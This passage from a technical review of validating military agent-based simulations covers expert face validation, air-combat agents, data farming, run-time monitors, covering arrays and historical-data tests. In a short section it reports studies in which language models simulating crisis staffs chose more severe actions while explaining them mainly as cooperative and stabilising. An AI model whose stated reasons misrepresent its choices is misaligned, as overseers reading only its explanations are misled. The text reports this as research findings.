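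Individual raters can also be unreliable. In *A Validation Methodology for Human Behavior Representation Models*, Goerger, Darken and McGinnis (2004) had 182 US Army officers assess an agent-based simulation of soldiers fighting in a village. Some officers believed they were judging real soldiers, while others knew the soldiers were simulated. Thirteen per cent gave no definite answer to at least a fifth of the questions. Sixteen per cent stuck to their first verdict in more than 90 per cent of later answers, even after seeing evidence against it. Thirty per cent gave overall marks that did not follow from their marks for the parts. Goerger (2004), in *Validating computational human behavior models*, concluded that such biases had a statistically significant effect on the assessments, and that a better rating scale could reduce it.

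### Pilots and simulated air combat

Kuroswiski, Medeiros and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond visual range air combat simulations*, involved pilots while still correcting the simulation. The study covered fights with long-range missiles, in which pilots rely on radar and careful timing. Each simulated pilot used the Unified Behavior Framework, as Kamrud's fighters did. Six managers proposed actions for tactics, weapons, data links, manoeuvres, radar and choice of target, and a master arbiter combined them.

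Each agent had more than 100 settings. The pilots helped pick the three they thought mattered most: how close to get before firing, how much danger to accept before starting to defend, and how much to accept before a last-ditch defence. The researchers argued that using a statistical analysis of the simulation to pick the settings would have been circular, because the simulation was what was being tested. They varied the three settings to make seven agents, from the aggressive Agent 1 to the very cautious Agent 7.

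Researchers tested an air combat simulation by flying two identical aircraft with identical behaviour towards each other from 220 km apart, so neither side should have had an advantage. At first, differences in heading of less than one degree decided many fights. Real pilots do not act on such exact data, so the researchers added small random errors to the agents' decisions, but a bias remained. Over 2,000 runs at 45° south, the blue aircraft won 40 per cent of fights and the red 34 per cent, while at 45° north red won 41 per cent and blue 34. The researchers traced this to their F-16 model, which responded faster when starting a left turn than a right one. They replaced it with a simpler model of an aircraft with F-22-like performance, and the bias disappeared. A pilot watching a single replay would probably have missed the fault, which the researchers found because they knew the two sides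 should win equally often.

The pilots then predicted whether each agent would score low, medium or high for offensiveness, defensiveness, lethality and evasiveness when it fought a copy of itself. Agreement between the predictions and the results averaged 85.7 per cent, but was only 63 per cent for Agent 4, which was more offensive and more lethal than the pilots expected. Predictions are better evidence than reactions to a replay, because the pilots cannot adjust them to fit what they see. Kuroswiski and colleagues treated low agreement as a reason to look closer, not as a failure, because the pilots might have been wrong.

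In the unequal fights, the agents' behaviour changed the results enormously.

| Fight | Blue wins | Red wins |
|---|---|---|
| Blue Agent 1 against red Agent 2, same missile | 77% | 19% |
| Blue Agent 1 against red Agent 3, same missile | 56% | 16% |
| Blue Agent 1 against red Agent 4, same missile | 6% | 63% |
| Same agent on both sides, longer-range missile for blue (blue's worst result in the first four cases) | 84% | 10% |
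| Two blue aircraft against one red, same agent throughout (average) | 42% | 1% |

In the first three rows, only red's behaviour changes, yet blue's share of wins falls from 77 to 6 per cent. Behaviour could also offset some of the advantage of a better missile, which had a maximum range of 65 km against 54 km. When blue flew as Agent 3 with the better missile, switching red to a more cautious agent raised blue's wins from 84 to 91 per cent, but a still more cautious red agent won 23 per cent of its fights. An analyst who used this simulation to choose a missile could easily mistake the effects of the agents' behaviour for differences between the missiles.

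Replays helped explain odd results, such as several fights involving the cautious Agent 5 in which neither side scored a hit. Agent 5 turned away early, and the enemy's pressure kept it from attacking again. The agents had no mission, such as holding a line, to bring them back to the fight.

Coordination between the two blue aircraft did not help when both used the same agent, and one coordinated formation won less often than aircraft acting separately. Kuroswiski and colleagues then assigned Agent 1's behaviour to the aircraft better placed to attack and Agent 5's to the more threatened one. Blue's results improved greatly, and every missile it fired hit. They took this as evidence that coordination is valuable, but a pilot reviewing the perfect hit rate should also ask whether red was defending itself sensibly.

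No fight had more than three aircraft, and one research team wrote the rules for all of them. The paper acknowledges that face validation alone is enough only for illustration and for understanding the scenario better, and that advice on real decisions would need real data.

### Language models as commanders and staffs

A simulation of a larger operation also needs headquarters that give orders, and researchers have tried using language models for this. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared three OpenAI models with 214 national security experts in 48 teams. In the game, a US carrier group faces Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. The players advise the president on rules for a new AI-enabled weapon, learn that it has misfired and caused casualties, and recommend a response. The researchers simulated 80 games per model, and in each game the model wrote the entire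 discussion of a six-person team.

The researchers found no statistically significant difference between how often GPT-3.5 and the experts chose 16 of the 21 possible actions. The same was true of 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the more capable models matched the experts on fewer actions. With 48 human teams, this method could easily miss a real difference in a rarely chosen action, a problem that an equivalence test avoids. When human teams had de-escalated in the first move, 65 per cent acted aggressively in the second, compared with 86 per cent for GPT-4o.

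The simulated discussions were less convincing than the choices. Players made short statements and rarely disagreed, which Lamparth and colleagues called "farcical harmony". Describing every player as a strict pacifist, or as an aggressive sociopath, made no significant difference to the actions. An expert who saw only the final choices could not have known this.

In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) tested six newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3, on four crisis exercises that groups of students had already played. The models made the same choice as the students in 25 to 54 per cent of 63 first-round decisions, but in only 16 to 33 per cent of 45 second-round decisions. Each decision offered three to six options, so random guessing would match the students 17 to 33 per cent of the time, about as often as the models did in the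 second round. The students were not experts, and another group of students might also have disagreed with them.

All six models chose more severe actions in the second round but explained their choices mainly in terms of cooperation and stability. A reviewer who read only the explanations could have thought the models were milder than they were. A single run is also a poor sample of a model's behaviour. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites research in which rewording a crisis prompt, or just running it again, changed the decisions.

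### When the real system is itself an AI

Agreement with human experts is evidence that a language model accurately simulates a human staff. But if the real headquarters will use a language model, agreement is evidence only that the model makes choices people would make. That matters to a commander deciding whether to trust the model, but a simulation has to reproduce the model's choices whether or not people would make them.

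Suppose an army used GPT-4o to make the decisions in that game, and an analyst simulated the model with an agent that copied the human experts perfectly. A panel of experts would probably approve the agent, but the figures from Lamparth and colleagues imply that it would choose 12 of the 21 actions at a different rate from GPT-4o. The proper referent is the fielded model itself, run many times in the same version and with the same instructions.

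Experts can make the opposite mistake and reject behaviour that is correct. The first enemy fighters that Toubman generated sometimes wavered between attacking one aircraft and defending against another. He thought this might be quite effective but ruled it out as "very unhumanlike", and changed the learning method to prevent it. That was reasonable for training pilots to fight human enemies, but an analyst predicting how a real AI-controlled fighter will behave would remove a valid finding by making the same change. The two munitions in the earlier example might also waver between two rules when they disagree about a vehicle.

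Experts can also accept behaviour that is plausible but wrong. In the earlier spacing example, the simulated pair settled while the real pair collided, and an experienced driver who saw both replays unlabelled would very likely mistake the simulated pair for the real one. Pilots who have encountered AI pilots in flight tests should be better judges of simulated behaviour, but only for the systems they have encountered.

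The Dupuy Institute has published a stricter view that satisfying one person's military judgement is not validation, and that combat models need testing against real combat. This seems right for measuring how accurate a simulation is, but it undervalues experts' ability to spot early that a simulation is wrong.

### The errors that experts catch

Having a few experts review replays costs far less than a live trial and can quickly catch errors that contradict what the experts know for certain. They would notice munitions that fly on after their batteries should be empty, aircraft that fire all their missiles at once, or a drone that reacts to a vehicle hidden behind a hill. They would also notice behaviour that serves no apparent purpose, such as Agent 5 abandoning the fight for good. The experts need no experience of AI to make these judgements, because batteries, hills and missions constrain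 a machine as they do a person. When a reviewer objects to something, the organiser should therefore ask whether it is impossible, contrary to orders or merely strange. If it is merely strange, the organiser should run the maker's software to see whether it does the same.

Experts are much less likely to catch errors in how often things happen. If a pair of munitions fails in 1 run out of 1,000, a reviewer who watches ten randomly chosen replays has about a 1 per cent chance of seeing a failure. A reviewer also cannot tell from a few replays that the simulated classifiers from two makers misclassify the same vehicles too rarely. Data farming, which runs a simulation many thousands of times over a planned range of inputs, produces far more replays than a panel could watch. Analysts can make better use of the panel's time by selecting the runs with the most extreme results and a few ordinary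 ones for comparison.

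## Experiments inside the simulation: finding errors and emergent behaviour

Analysts run a simulation many times, first to find programming errors and then to look for group behaviour that nobody predicted. They find the errors first because they could easily mistake the effect of an error for new group behaviour.

### Checking the code against known answers

Verification starts with cases where someone can work out the right answer beforehand. In the earlier spacing example, two vehicles with a *k* of 0.9 that start 10 metres too far apart must be 8 metres too close after one step. If the program gives any other figure, it does not follow its design. Symmetry can also provide the answer. Two identical sides should win equally often, and Kuroswiski and colleagues noticed that theirs did not.

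For most runs of a large simulation, nobody can work out the right answer. Programmers also tend to test the settings they think of, and some errors appear only under settings nobody considers.

### Data farming

In *Squashing Bugs and Improving Design*, Aros and McDonald (2023) used data farming to find such errors in WRENCH, a simulation of a security force facing a crowd of civilians. Each simulated civilian has a level of fear, anger and hostility, and a belief about whether the force is legitimate. Civilians form groups, which can merge into larger ones. The force patrols the roads, guards a compound and chooses between lethal and less harmful weapons.

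In one experiment, Aros and McDonald varied ten inputs. Five were lists of options, including eight sets of rules of engagement and ten sets of weapons, and these five alone have 1,440 combinations. Trying only five values for each of the other inputs would raise that to 4.5 million. They ran 100 of the combinations, 30 times each with different random numbers, or 3,000 runs in all. They chose the 100 so that each option appeared about equally often and no two inputs varied together. If the gentlest force had always carried the mildest weapons, they could not have told whether its gentleness or its weapons calmed the crowd.

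A larger experiment had 55,330 runs. By then the team believed it had fixed every error that could stop the program, but the new runs exposed two more. One occurred in five of the runs and the other in three. If the rarer error was equally likely in every run, an experiment with 3,000 runs would have had about a 15 per cent chance of exposing it.

Errors that do not stop the program are harder to notice. When the researchers counted the groups that civilians formed out of fear, they found fewer basic groups than groups of groups, which seemed the wrong way round. Groups that formed for friendlier reasons did not have this pattern. The cause was a formula that multiplied a civilian's search distance by the size level of the group it already belonged to. The level was zero for a civilian on its own, so frightened individuals could join only people who were almost exactly where they were.

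The researchers found another error, which did not show in the averages, by plotting individual civilians over time. Some civilians changed their opinion of the force far too quickly. The program kept a list of the weapon effects each civilian had suffered or witnessed, but failed to clear it after each change of opinion, so it counted old events repeatedly.

Aros and McDonald treat a surprising result as possible emergent behaviour only after ruling out first a coding error and then a design mistake. In one result that passed both checks, patrol vehicles sometimes spent a very long time stuck behind people in the road. The researchers suspected that crowds gathered near the compound when the force was gentle and nobody had yet broken in. They tested this with a partition tree, which repeatedly splits the runs by whichever condition best separates long delays from short ones. The longest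 delays, averaging about 982 seconds, occurred in runs with at least 70 protesters at the end, a cautious or nurturing force, and no intruder in the first 32 seconds.

The researchers accepted the delays as valid for patrols that do not try to clear the road, and they mention supporting real events without describing them. But the simulated patrols had no way of moving people on, and a real patrol would probably try something before 16 minutes had passed. The delays were emergent behaviour, but they were also a sign that WRENCH was missing this ability, which Aros and McDonald concluded was worth adding.

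WRENCH represents people, and one team wrote all its rules and could read all its code. An analyst who runs several manufacturers' software in one simulation may be unable to read any of it. The analyst would then have to take any suspicious result back to the manufacturers, each of whom might blame another's product.

### Monitors that watch each run

End-of-run totals can miss a fault that comes and goes during the run. A run-time monitor is code that checks a condition while the simulation is running and records any breach. In *Verification & Validation of Agent Based Simulations using the VOMAS*, Niazi, Hussain and Kolberg (2017) proposed building monitors as a Virtual Overlay Multi-agent System (VOMAS), a second set of agents laid over the simulated ones.

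The modeller and people who know the real system agree on the monitors' "watches", which are values to record, and "invariants", which are conditions that the run must never break. A manager agent coordinates the monitors, and a logger keeps a record for later study. Some monitors have a position in the simulated space and check the agents that pass near them. In a simulation of wolves and sheep, for example, an invariant might be that the wolves never die out. If they do, the program reports it and can stop the run, since the remaining data may be useless.

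For the two munitions, an analyst could set the following invariants.

- No munition flies on after its battery is empty.
- No munition reacts to a message before its partner has sent it.
- No munition attacks a vehicle that its partner has just reported as friendly.

A breach of either of the first two rules must be an error in the simulation. The battery rule catches a bad flight model, and the message rule catches linked simulators processing events out of order, a fault that Mittal and Risco-Martín warned of. But a munition that attacks despite its partner's report may be behaving as the real one would. The analyst should therefore decide beforehand which breaches count as errors and which as findings.

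These monitors use only an agent's outward behaviour, so they also work on software that a manufacturer keeps secret. In WRENCH, a limit on how far an opinion could move in one second would probably have caught the uncleared list much earlier. Niazi and colleagues illustrate the method on a simulation of researchers choosing where to publish, but they do not measure how many errors it catches. The method cannot catch a problem for which nobody has written a condition.

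### Covering the interactions

A monitor can detect a problem only if it occurs in a run, so analysts have to choose their runs well. Ten types of drone can form 45 pairs, and if 20 yes-or-no conditions could also vary, such as whether it is raining, there would be about 47 million possible situations.

Testers can avoid testing every combination of settings by assuming that a failure requires only two or three particular settings to coincide. *Test and Evaluation Framework for Multi-Agent Systems of Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (Lanus, Hernandez and colleagues, 2021) includes a technique based on this assumption, called combinatorial interaction testing. The tester lists the factors, picks a few values for each, and excludes combinations that must not occur. The tester also chooses a "strength", which is the largest number of coinciding settings that the tests must cover. Software then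 produces a covering array, a table with a column for each factor and a row for each test, in which every allowed combination of that many settings appears at least once.

The array below has strength 2 and covers four conditions for the pair of munitions.

| Run | Message delay | Jamming | Ground | Battery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Short | Off | Open | Full |
| 2 | Short | On | Trees | Low |
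| 3 | Long | Off | Trees | Low |
| 4 | Long | On | Open | Low |
| 5 | Long | On | Trees | Full |

The five runs include all four combinations of settings for any two columns, such as delay and ground. They therefore cover all 24 pairs of settings, while testing every combination of the four conditions would take 16 runs.

However, no row combines a long delay, no jamming and open ground. Suppose the munitions ignore messages when they detect jamming, and a late message matters only in the open, where the tank can move quickly. The pair would then fail only in a situation the array leaves out. An array of strength 3 would include it, and would need eight runs for four conditions.

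This method saves more runs as the number of conditions grows. Eight runs can cover every pair of settings among 20 yes-or-no conditions, so a tester could try all 45 pairs of drones in 360 runs, instead of the 47 million needed to try every combination of settings.

Lanus and colleagues write that a covering array is guaranteed to detect failures caused by interactions up to its strength. This holds only if the failure happens every time the settings coincide. If a pair of settings causes a failure in only 1 run out of 1,000, the tester must repeat that row about 3,000 times for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. The tester also has to reduce each continuous quantity to a few values. If the munitions stall only when messages arrive between 1.4 and 1.6 seconds late, tests at half a second and three seconds will miss the fault. When a test fails, the array does not necessarily show which combination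 caused the failure.

Lanus and colleagues apply their framework to an imagined network of satellites that watches shipping and follows suspicious vessels. They would first test the software that assigns tasks to the satellites in simulation, where tests are cheap enough to use a high-strength covering array. The factors might include a vessel's type, size, location and country of origin. They would then add runs wherever the results were uncertain or changed sharply. They would run fewer tests with real hardware, and the fewest with the whole network in orbit.

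They also point out that ordinary covering arrays can waste tests on identical units. If two identical satellites swap positions, this counts as a new test in an ordinary covering array, although nothing has changed. The same problem would affect any force with several copies of one drone. Excluding all such duplicates can take a lot of computing when the group is large. However, once one satellite has suffered damage or learned something that the other has not, swapping them makes a different test.

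### LANTERN: searching for rare, extreme events

*AI-driven adaptive analysis for finding emergent behavior in military capability design* describes LANTERN, a search method for behaviour that occurs only in a narrow range of inputs, or in only a few runs with the same inputs. The search is adaptive, meaning that it uses the results so far to choose the next run, whereas a covering array fixes all the runs in advance. The *Journal of Defense Modeling and Simulation* published the paper online in 2024 and in its April 2026 issue.

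The paper defines emergent behaviour as rare, extreme events. An event is extreme if some outcome is much higher or lower than elsewhere. It is rare if few inputs produce it, if the inputs that can produce it do so only occasionally, or both. The definition comes from doctoral research at the Georgia Institute of Technology. According to the thesis defence notice (Georgia Tech, 2023), it appeals because analysts can search for extreme values with optimisation methods, which are faster than random sampling.

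Rare, extreme results differ from emergent behaviour, which appears only in a group. If two munitions circled until their batteries ran out every time they disagreed, and they disagreed in 18 per cent of runs, the behaviour would be emergent but not rare. A lone aircraft can also produce a rare and extreme result by finding a gap between two missile sites. The paper accepts that rare, extreme results are only an inconclusive sign of important interactions.

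#### How the search chooses its next run

After initial runs, the search fits a surrogate model, a statistical approximation of the simulation that takes little compute to run. LANTERN uses a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar inputs tend to give similar outcomes. For any untried input, it gives a predicted outcome, μ, and a standard deviation, σ, which is small near existing runs and large far from them.

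A rule then scores the untried inputs. One common rule that LANTERN can use is expected improvement, the average amount by which a new run would beat the best result so far, *f*\*, if any result below *f*\* counts as zero improvement:

EI = (μ − *f*\*) Φ(*z*) + σ φ(*z*), where *z* = (μ − *f*\*) / σ.

Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*, and φ(*z*) is the height of the normal curve at *z*.

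Suppose the best survival rate so far is 0.50. At input A, the surrogate predicts 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.02. At input B, far from any earlier run, it predicts 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.20. The expected improvement is about 0.022 at A and 0.040 at B, so the search tries B next, even though its predicted survival rate is lower. The analyst adds the new result, refits the surrogate and repeats the process.

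This works well when the outcome changes smoothly, but it can miss a narrow peak between two runs. LANTERN therefore proceeds in stages. The analyst sets up the scenario, makes a spread of initial runs and tries an ordinary optimiser. More specialised searches follow. One, PIONEER, divides the range of inputs into sections and lowers the score of peaks it has already found, so that the search moves elsewhere. Another, VarBO, looks for inputs where repeated runs vary much more than the surrogate predicts. The analyst then examines the results, decides what might still be missing and starts another round.

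#### What the search found and what it cost

The paper reports tests of LANTERN on two scenarios in AFSIM. In one, aircraft fly through air defences to a target, and in the other, two teams of four fighters meet.

| | Air defences | Four against four |
|---|---|---|
| Input varied | Where the aircraft turn | Fraction of maximum range at which red fires |
| Outcome | Survival of the aircraft | Average distance by which missiles miss |
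| Simulations in the dense reference set | 300,000 | 40,000 |
| Points in each search | 10 initial, 120 chosen | 10 initial, 250 chosen |
| Specialised search | PIONEER | VarBO |
| Result | 88% of the peaks, at 3% of the reference set's cost | 140% more rare events than random sampling |

In the air-defence scenario, survival had three narrow peaks, each a route through the defences. The ordinary optimiser settled on one and did not explore the others. PIONEER found 88 per cent of the peaks over eight searches, which would be 21 out of 24. The 97 per cent saving is relative to a reference set that was probably far denser than needed to find three peaks. PIONEER was four times as successful at finding all three as random sampling, which is a fairer comparison.

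The fighter scenario had two firing ranges at which missiles occasionally missed by an extreme distance. VarBO needed 58 per cent fewer simulations than random sampling to find such events, but in the example the paper plots, both methods failed to find one of the two ranges. VarBO has to come across an extreme result early before it can concentrate on the area around it. Each point was also an average of ten runs, which would dilute an extreme result that occurred in only one of them.

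Both demonstrations varied a single input and used scripted agents. A mixed group of AI systems would have dozens of inputs, and the paper leaves searches over several inputs for future work. Unlike random sampling, these searches also have no mathematical guarantee of eventually finding everything.

The paper assumes that some other process has removed the errors from the simulation. This is a large assumption, because programming errors can also produce rare and extreme results, which a search for extremes will be good at finding. An air force that used LANTERN would do well to apply Aros and McDonald's checks to each discovery before changing any tactics.

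### Measuring a group pattern

An analyst who finds an odd run needs a way to measure the pattern in it to look for the same pattern in other runs and eventually in real flights. For a swarm that moves together, a common measure is the order parameter. To calculate it, the analyst treats each robot's heading as an arrow of length 1, averages the arrows and takes the length of the result. The order parameter is 1 if all the robots face the same way and close to 0 if they face in all directions.

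*Bugs with Features* (2025) used this measure on simulated robots modelled on young locusts, and found that larger swarms took longer to align and aligned less completely. The researchers excluded stationary and very slow robots because they wanted to know whether the healthy ones stayed aligned, but a commander who needs the whole swarm to arrive would want the faulty ones counted.

#### Learned pursuit

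There may be no obvious way to measure a learned behaviour. Sharma, Zaroukian and colleagues (2022) studied such a behaviour at the US Army Research Laboratory in *Emergent Behaviors in Multi-Agent Target Acquisition*. They trained three pursuers and one evader together over 100,000 short games in an empty two-dimensional arena. They then stopped the training and replaced the pursuers with scripted ones. "Chasers" headed straight for the evader, while "interceptors" headed for the point where they could cut it off.

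The researchers measured the evader's behaviour in three ways. They counted collisions over 1,000 games, and found 99,700 with the original pursuers, 1,377 with three interceptors and 144 with three chasers. The evader's average distance from the middle of its own track was between 0.75 and 0.85 with the original pursuers but between 0.50 and 0.55 with the scripted teams, against which it flew in tighter circles of two distinct sizes. The researchers also divided the arena into squares and counted how long the evader spent in each. Using only these counts, the best of ten classification programs identified with 98.7 per cent accuracy which of five pursuing teams the evader had faced.

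Sharma and colleagues concluded that a trained agent may have effective behaviours that do not appear until it meets an unfamiliar opponent. A maker could miss these behaviours if it tests a drone only alongside the partners the drone trained with. The study had only four simulated agents. U.S. Army (2022) described the setting as highly simplified and said the researchers planned to move towards a real army environment.

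In later work, both sides learned. Xu and Dang (2025), in *Emergent behaviors in multiagent pursuit evasion games*, trained pursuers and evaders on a grid and described the pursuit in terms of six basic actions, including flanking. *Evader-Agnostic Team-Based Pursuit Strategies in Partially-Observable Environments* (2025) describes a program that watched the evader during the game, identified which of two learned strategies it was using, and switched the pursuers to the matching response. The program was right 98 per cent of the time in training. Switching helped pursuers that started with the wrong response but hurt those that started with the right one. A team that adapts to its opponent can therefore perform worse when it misidentifies the opponent's strategy, and testers would have to measure that as well.

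#### Is the pattern a property of the group?

None of these figures shows whether a pattern belongs to the group or to its members. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, describe a test based on prediction. The analyst picks a group feature *V*, such as the swarm's spread, and asks whether its present value predicts its future value, *V*′, better than the members' individual states *X* do:

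Ψ = *I*(*V*; *V*′) − [*I*(*X*₁; *V*′) + *I*(*X*₂; *V*′) + …].

*I* is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. A positive Ψ is evidence of emergence.

Suppose two drones each turn left or right, apparently at random, except that if their turns match at one step, they match at the next, and if they differ, they differ again. Knowing one drone's turn doesn't help predict whether the next turns will match, but knowing whether the current turns match predicts it exactly, so Ψ = 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 bit. Now suppose both drones always fly the same way, left or right, and never change. If *V* is their shared direction, knowing either drone's direction is enough to predict it, so Ψ = 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 bit. The second pair has a negative Ψ even though its order parameter is 1, the maximum. Riedl and Rosas warn that members that duplicate one another can push the score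 below zero even when real group effects exist, so a negative score is not evidence that a swarm has no such effects.

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) describes an experiment in which ten language-model agents each chose a whole number, and the total had to match a hidden target. The agents could not see one another's choices or the size of the group, and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. Tests detected emergence in these groups, but emergence alone did not predict success. Groups did better when their members both played different roles and worked towards the same goal. Stable coordination appeared only when agents were instructed to think about what the others might do. The models, such as GPT-4.1, have newer successors, and guessing numbers is very different from flying drones. But the tests need only records of what each member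 and the whole group did, which a drone simulation can easily supply.

Drones may also move together because something outside the group affects them all. If two drones turn at the same moment, one may be following the other, or both may be avoiding the same hill. In a simulation, the analyst can find out which by moving one drone and rerunning the scene with everything else unchanged. At the Army Research Laboratory, Zaroukian, Fernandez and Asher developed a related technique, state-space perturbation, for learned agents.

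### From a simulated finding to the real systems

Suppose a search finds that the two simulated munitions stall when messages arrive about 1.5 seconds late. This is a hypothesis about the real munitions, and the analyst can make it more specific by removing the rule to look again, which is the suspected cause, and checking whether the stall disappears. The analyst then repeats the run with the makers' own software and in a more detailed simulation. By then the analyst should be able to tell a test range what delay to impose and what to expect. If the real munitions attack or abort at that delay instead of stalling, the simulation is wrong about the behaviour that mattered most.

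A search that finds no failures is harder to use. If 3,000 randomly drawn runs contain no failure, the analyst can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. This bound applies only to the simulation, and only to situations drawn in the same way. The calculation is not valid for an adaptive search, because it does not draw its runs at random.

The results also depend on which inputs the analyst varies. In the spacing example, runs with *k* fixed at 0.9 never end in a collision. If the analyst instead treats *k* as uncertain and tries evenly spaced values from 0.5 to 1.5, half the pairs will fail, showing that the boundary is at 1. Data farming can find such boundaries in systems too complicated for algebra, provided that the analyst knows which quantities are uncertain. If the real munitions follow a rule that nobody has put into the simulation, there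 is no input to vary, and the analyst must learn the rule from the makers or from records of the munitions in use.

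## Reusing historical test, exercise and combat data

Armed forces hold many records of real systems in use, from the flight logs of a single drone to accounts of whole campaigns. Comparing a simulation with these records costs much less than running a new trial. But a simulation gives a spread of results, and the records show only one outcome for each event.

A single combat outcome is weak evidence for choosing between simulations. Suppose a pair of munitions hits the right vehicle in 60 per cent of runs of one simulation and 90 per cent of runs of another. If the records contain one real attack by such a pair and it succeeded, this favours the second simulation by only three to two. A failure would have favoured the first by four to one, which is still far from proof. Most combat records have this limitation because each battle happens only once.

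### Hunting submarines in the Bay of Biscay

A campaign that lasts for months may offer something closer to repeated trials. In *Simulation Validation with Historic Outcomes*, Champagne and Hill (2005) simulated the Allied air search for German submarines in the Bay of Biscay during the Second World War and treated each month as a separate observation.

Heath and Hill describe the Allied search for U-boats in the Bay of Biscay in *Developing an Agent-Based Modeling Verification and Validation Approach*. From 1941 to 1944, U-boats from ports in occupied France had to cross the bay to reach Allied convoys in the Atlantic. The Allies searched there because the ports were heavily defended and the ocean beyond was too large. A U-boat could travel about 100 nautical miles on its batteries before it had to surface for nearly three hours to recharge. It made about 10 knots on the surface and 2.5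 knots below, so its captain had to choose between a fast, exposed crossing and a slow, hidden one. Surfacing at night was usually safer, but if every captain did so, the Allies could limit their searches to the night. The Allies also fitted their aircraft with radar. The Germans responded with receivers that warned of it, but the receivers gave off radio waves that Allied aircraft could track.

The campaign therefore had many interacting units and two sides that adapted to each other, as a battle between groups of AI systems would. But people made all the decisions, and their equipment changed over months rather than overnight.

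In the simulation, every U-boat and aircraft is an agent. Seventy U-boats start at random positions and move about for 12 simulated months before the search begins, so that they settle into a realistic pattern. Reinforcements then arrive in their historical numbers. The aircraft fly from one British base and search an area of 200 by 350 nautical miles, square by square. Heath and Hill give these rules for the first period. An aircraft searches for seven hours but returns early if it attacks. U-boats surface at night and dive if they detect an aircraft. An aircraft that detects a U-boat has a 2 per cent chance of killing it.

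Champagne and Hill simulated two periods, October 1942 to March 1943 and April to September 1943. They chose these because each side's technology stayed roughly constant within each period, although it changed between them. They ran each period 20 times and compared flying hours, sightings and kills with the historical record.

They first compared the six-month totals with confidence intervals around the simulation's averages. Three of the six comparisons showed statistically significant differences, though they considered these too small to matter in practice. They were more worried that this method treats the real total as the average of all the ways the campaign could have gone, an assumption nobody can check. They then compared monthly averages, and the interval for the real campaign overlapped the interval for every run. But with 20 comparisons at once, the overall confidence level was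 close to zero.

#### Making many samples from six months

Their third method begins with a bootstrap, which creates new samples by drawing repeatedly from an existing one. In the first period, the Allies made 18, 19, 14, 10, 32 and 42 sightings in successive months. The computer draws six numbers at random from these, with repeats allowed. The first draw gave 14, 18, 10, 42, 42 and 42, a total of 168, which is more than the 108 sightings in the first simulation run.

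The computer repeats this for all 20 runs and counts how often the simulation's total is larger. In the example Champagne and Hill give in full, it was larger nine times, smaller ten times and equal once. A sign test then checks whether the split is more uneven than chance would usually produce, and a nine-to-ten split clearly is not. They repeated the procedure 20 times for each measure, with new draws each time. The table shows how often the sign test rejected the simulation.

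| Measure | October 1942 to March 1943 | April to September 1943 |
|---|---|---|
| Flying hours | 15% | 5% |
| Sightings | 15% | 0% |
| Kills | 25% | 0% |

Champagne and Hill judged the simulation sufficiently valid, while leaving the final decision to whoever has to bear the risk of using it.

The method assumes that the months are independent and come from the same distribution. Sightings in the first period had a correlation of 0.53 from one month to the next, which suggests that they were not independent, but six months are too few to be sure. Bootstrapping blocks of successive months can account for such correlation, but it needs more data than was available.

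The sightings in the second period, on which the test never rejected the simulation, show a more serious weakness.

| Month in 1943 | Real sightings | Fewest in 20 runs | Most in 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 52 | 35 | 60 |
| May | 98 | 29 | 60 |
| June | 60 | 44 | 67 |
| July | 81 | 43 | 79 |
| August | 7 | 45 | 75 |
| September | 21 | 48 | 79 |

In four of the six months, the real number of sightings lies outside the range of all 20 runs. The test did not detect this because it compares only six-month totals, and the monthly errors nearly cancelled out. The Allies made 319 sightings in total, and the simulation averaged about 334.

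Real sightings fell from 81 in July to 7 in August, while kills fell only from 13 to 5. The campaign had surely changed, so the six months were probably not draws from one distribution. Months this uneven also make the test poor at detecting errors, because the resampled totals vary so much. By a rough calculation, a single sign test has an 80 per cent chance of detecting an error in total sightings only if the error is about 70, more than a fifth of the real six-month total. Repeating the test 20 times adds little, because each repetition uses the same six months and the same 20 runs.

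Whether this matters depends on the intended use. A planner could reasonably use this simulation to estimate how many sightings six months of flying will produce, but it would be a poor guide to how quickly results change when the enemy changes tactics. Similarly, an analyst who compared a simulated drone swarm with the real one only by total successful strikes could overlook that the two stall at different times.

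### Measuring behaviour at the National Training Center

Analysts can also use old records to supply a simulation's inputs. Cady (2018) used records of US Army exercises this way in *Using the National Training Center Instrumentation System to Aid Simulation-Based Acquisition*, a dissertation at RAND's graduate school. Cady first rated the four sources of data that combat modellers usually draw on and found each weak in quantity, detail or realism. Records of real combat are highly realistic, but there are few of them. Operational tests produce very detailed data, but little of it. Other simulations can supply any amount of detailed data but are the least realistic source. Experts know what combat is like but cannot give precise figures.

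Even a well-documented battle leaves large gaps in the record. In February 1991, a US armoured regiment defeated an Iraqi brigade in a sandstorm at 73 Easting. Researchers arrived about two weeks later to reconstruct the battle for a simulation. They interviewed the American troops, examined vehicle tracks and wrecks, and reviewed radio recordings. The soldiers' memories did not always match the recordings, and the researchers learned much less about the Iraqis' actions than about the Americans' actions. They could not always tell what had destroyed a vehicle, or when.

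Cady thought the National Training Center, in California's Mojave Desert, could provide plentiful, detailed and realistic data. The center runs about ten exercises a year, each with two weeks of mock combat involving some 5,000 soldiers. Weapons fire harmless lasers, sensors on the targets register hits, and satellite trackers report where vehicles are. A central database stores the shots, hits and positions.

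From these records, Cady extracted four measures of how tank and armoured infantry companies behave:

- **Probability of hit**, by weapon, distance, and whether the shooter and target were moving.
- **Rate of fire**, based on the fastest rate each vehicle achieved over 20 seconds of a fight.
- **Dispersion**, the typical distance from a vehicle to its nearest neighbour in the same unit.
- **Unit speed**, how fast the centre of a company moved while in contact with the enemy.

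The database does not reliably record which shot caused which hit, so Cady wrote a program to match them. The results for infantry fighting vehicles looked irregular, so he used only the tanks' hit probabilities.

Cady then used the measures in place of the standard values in the Joint Conflict and Tactical Simulation (JCATS), a widely used combat simulation. In the scenario, a force with Russian-designed tanks attacks a battalion with American tanks near Jekabpils in Latvia. He made five versions, which differed in the size of the attacking force, how far vehicles on both sides could see and whether the defenders stayed put. He ran each version 30 times with each set of inputs, for a total of 300 runs. The table gives his statistical estimates for the middle settings.

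| Outcome | Standard inputs | Training centre inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders' share of all kills | 88% | 79% |
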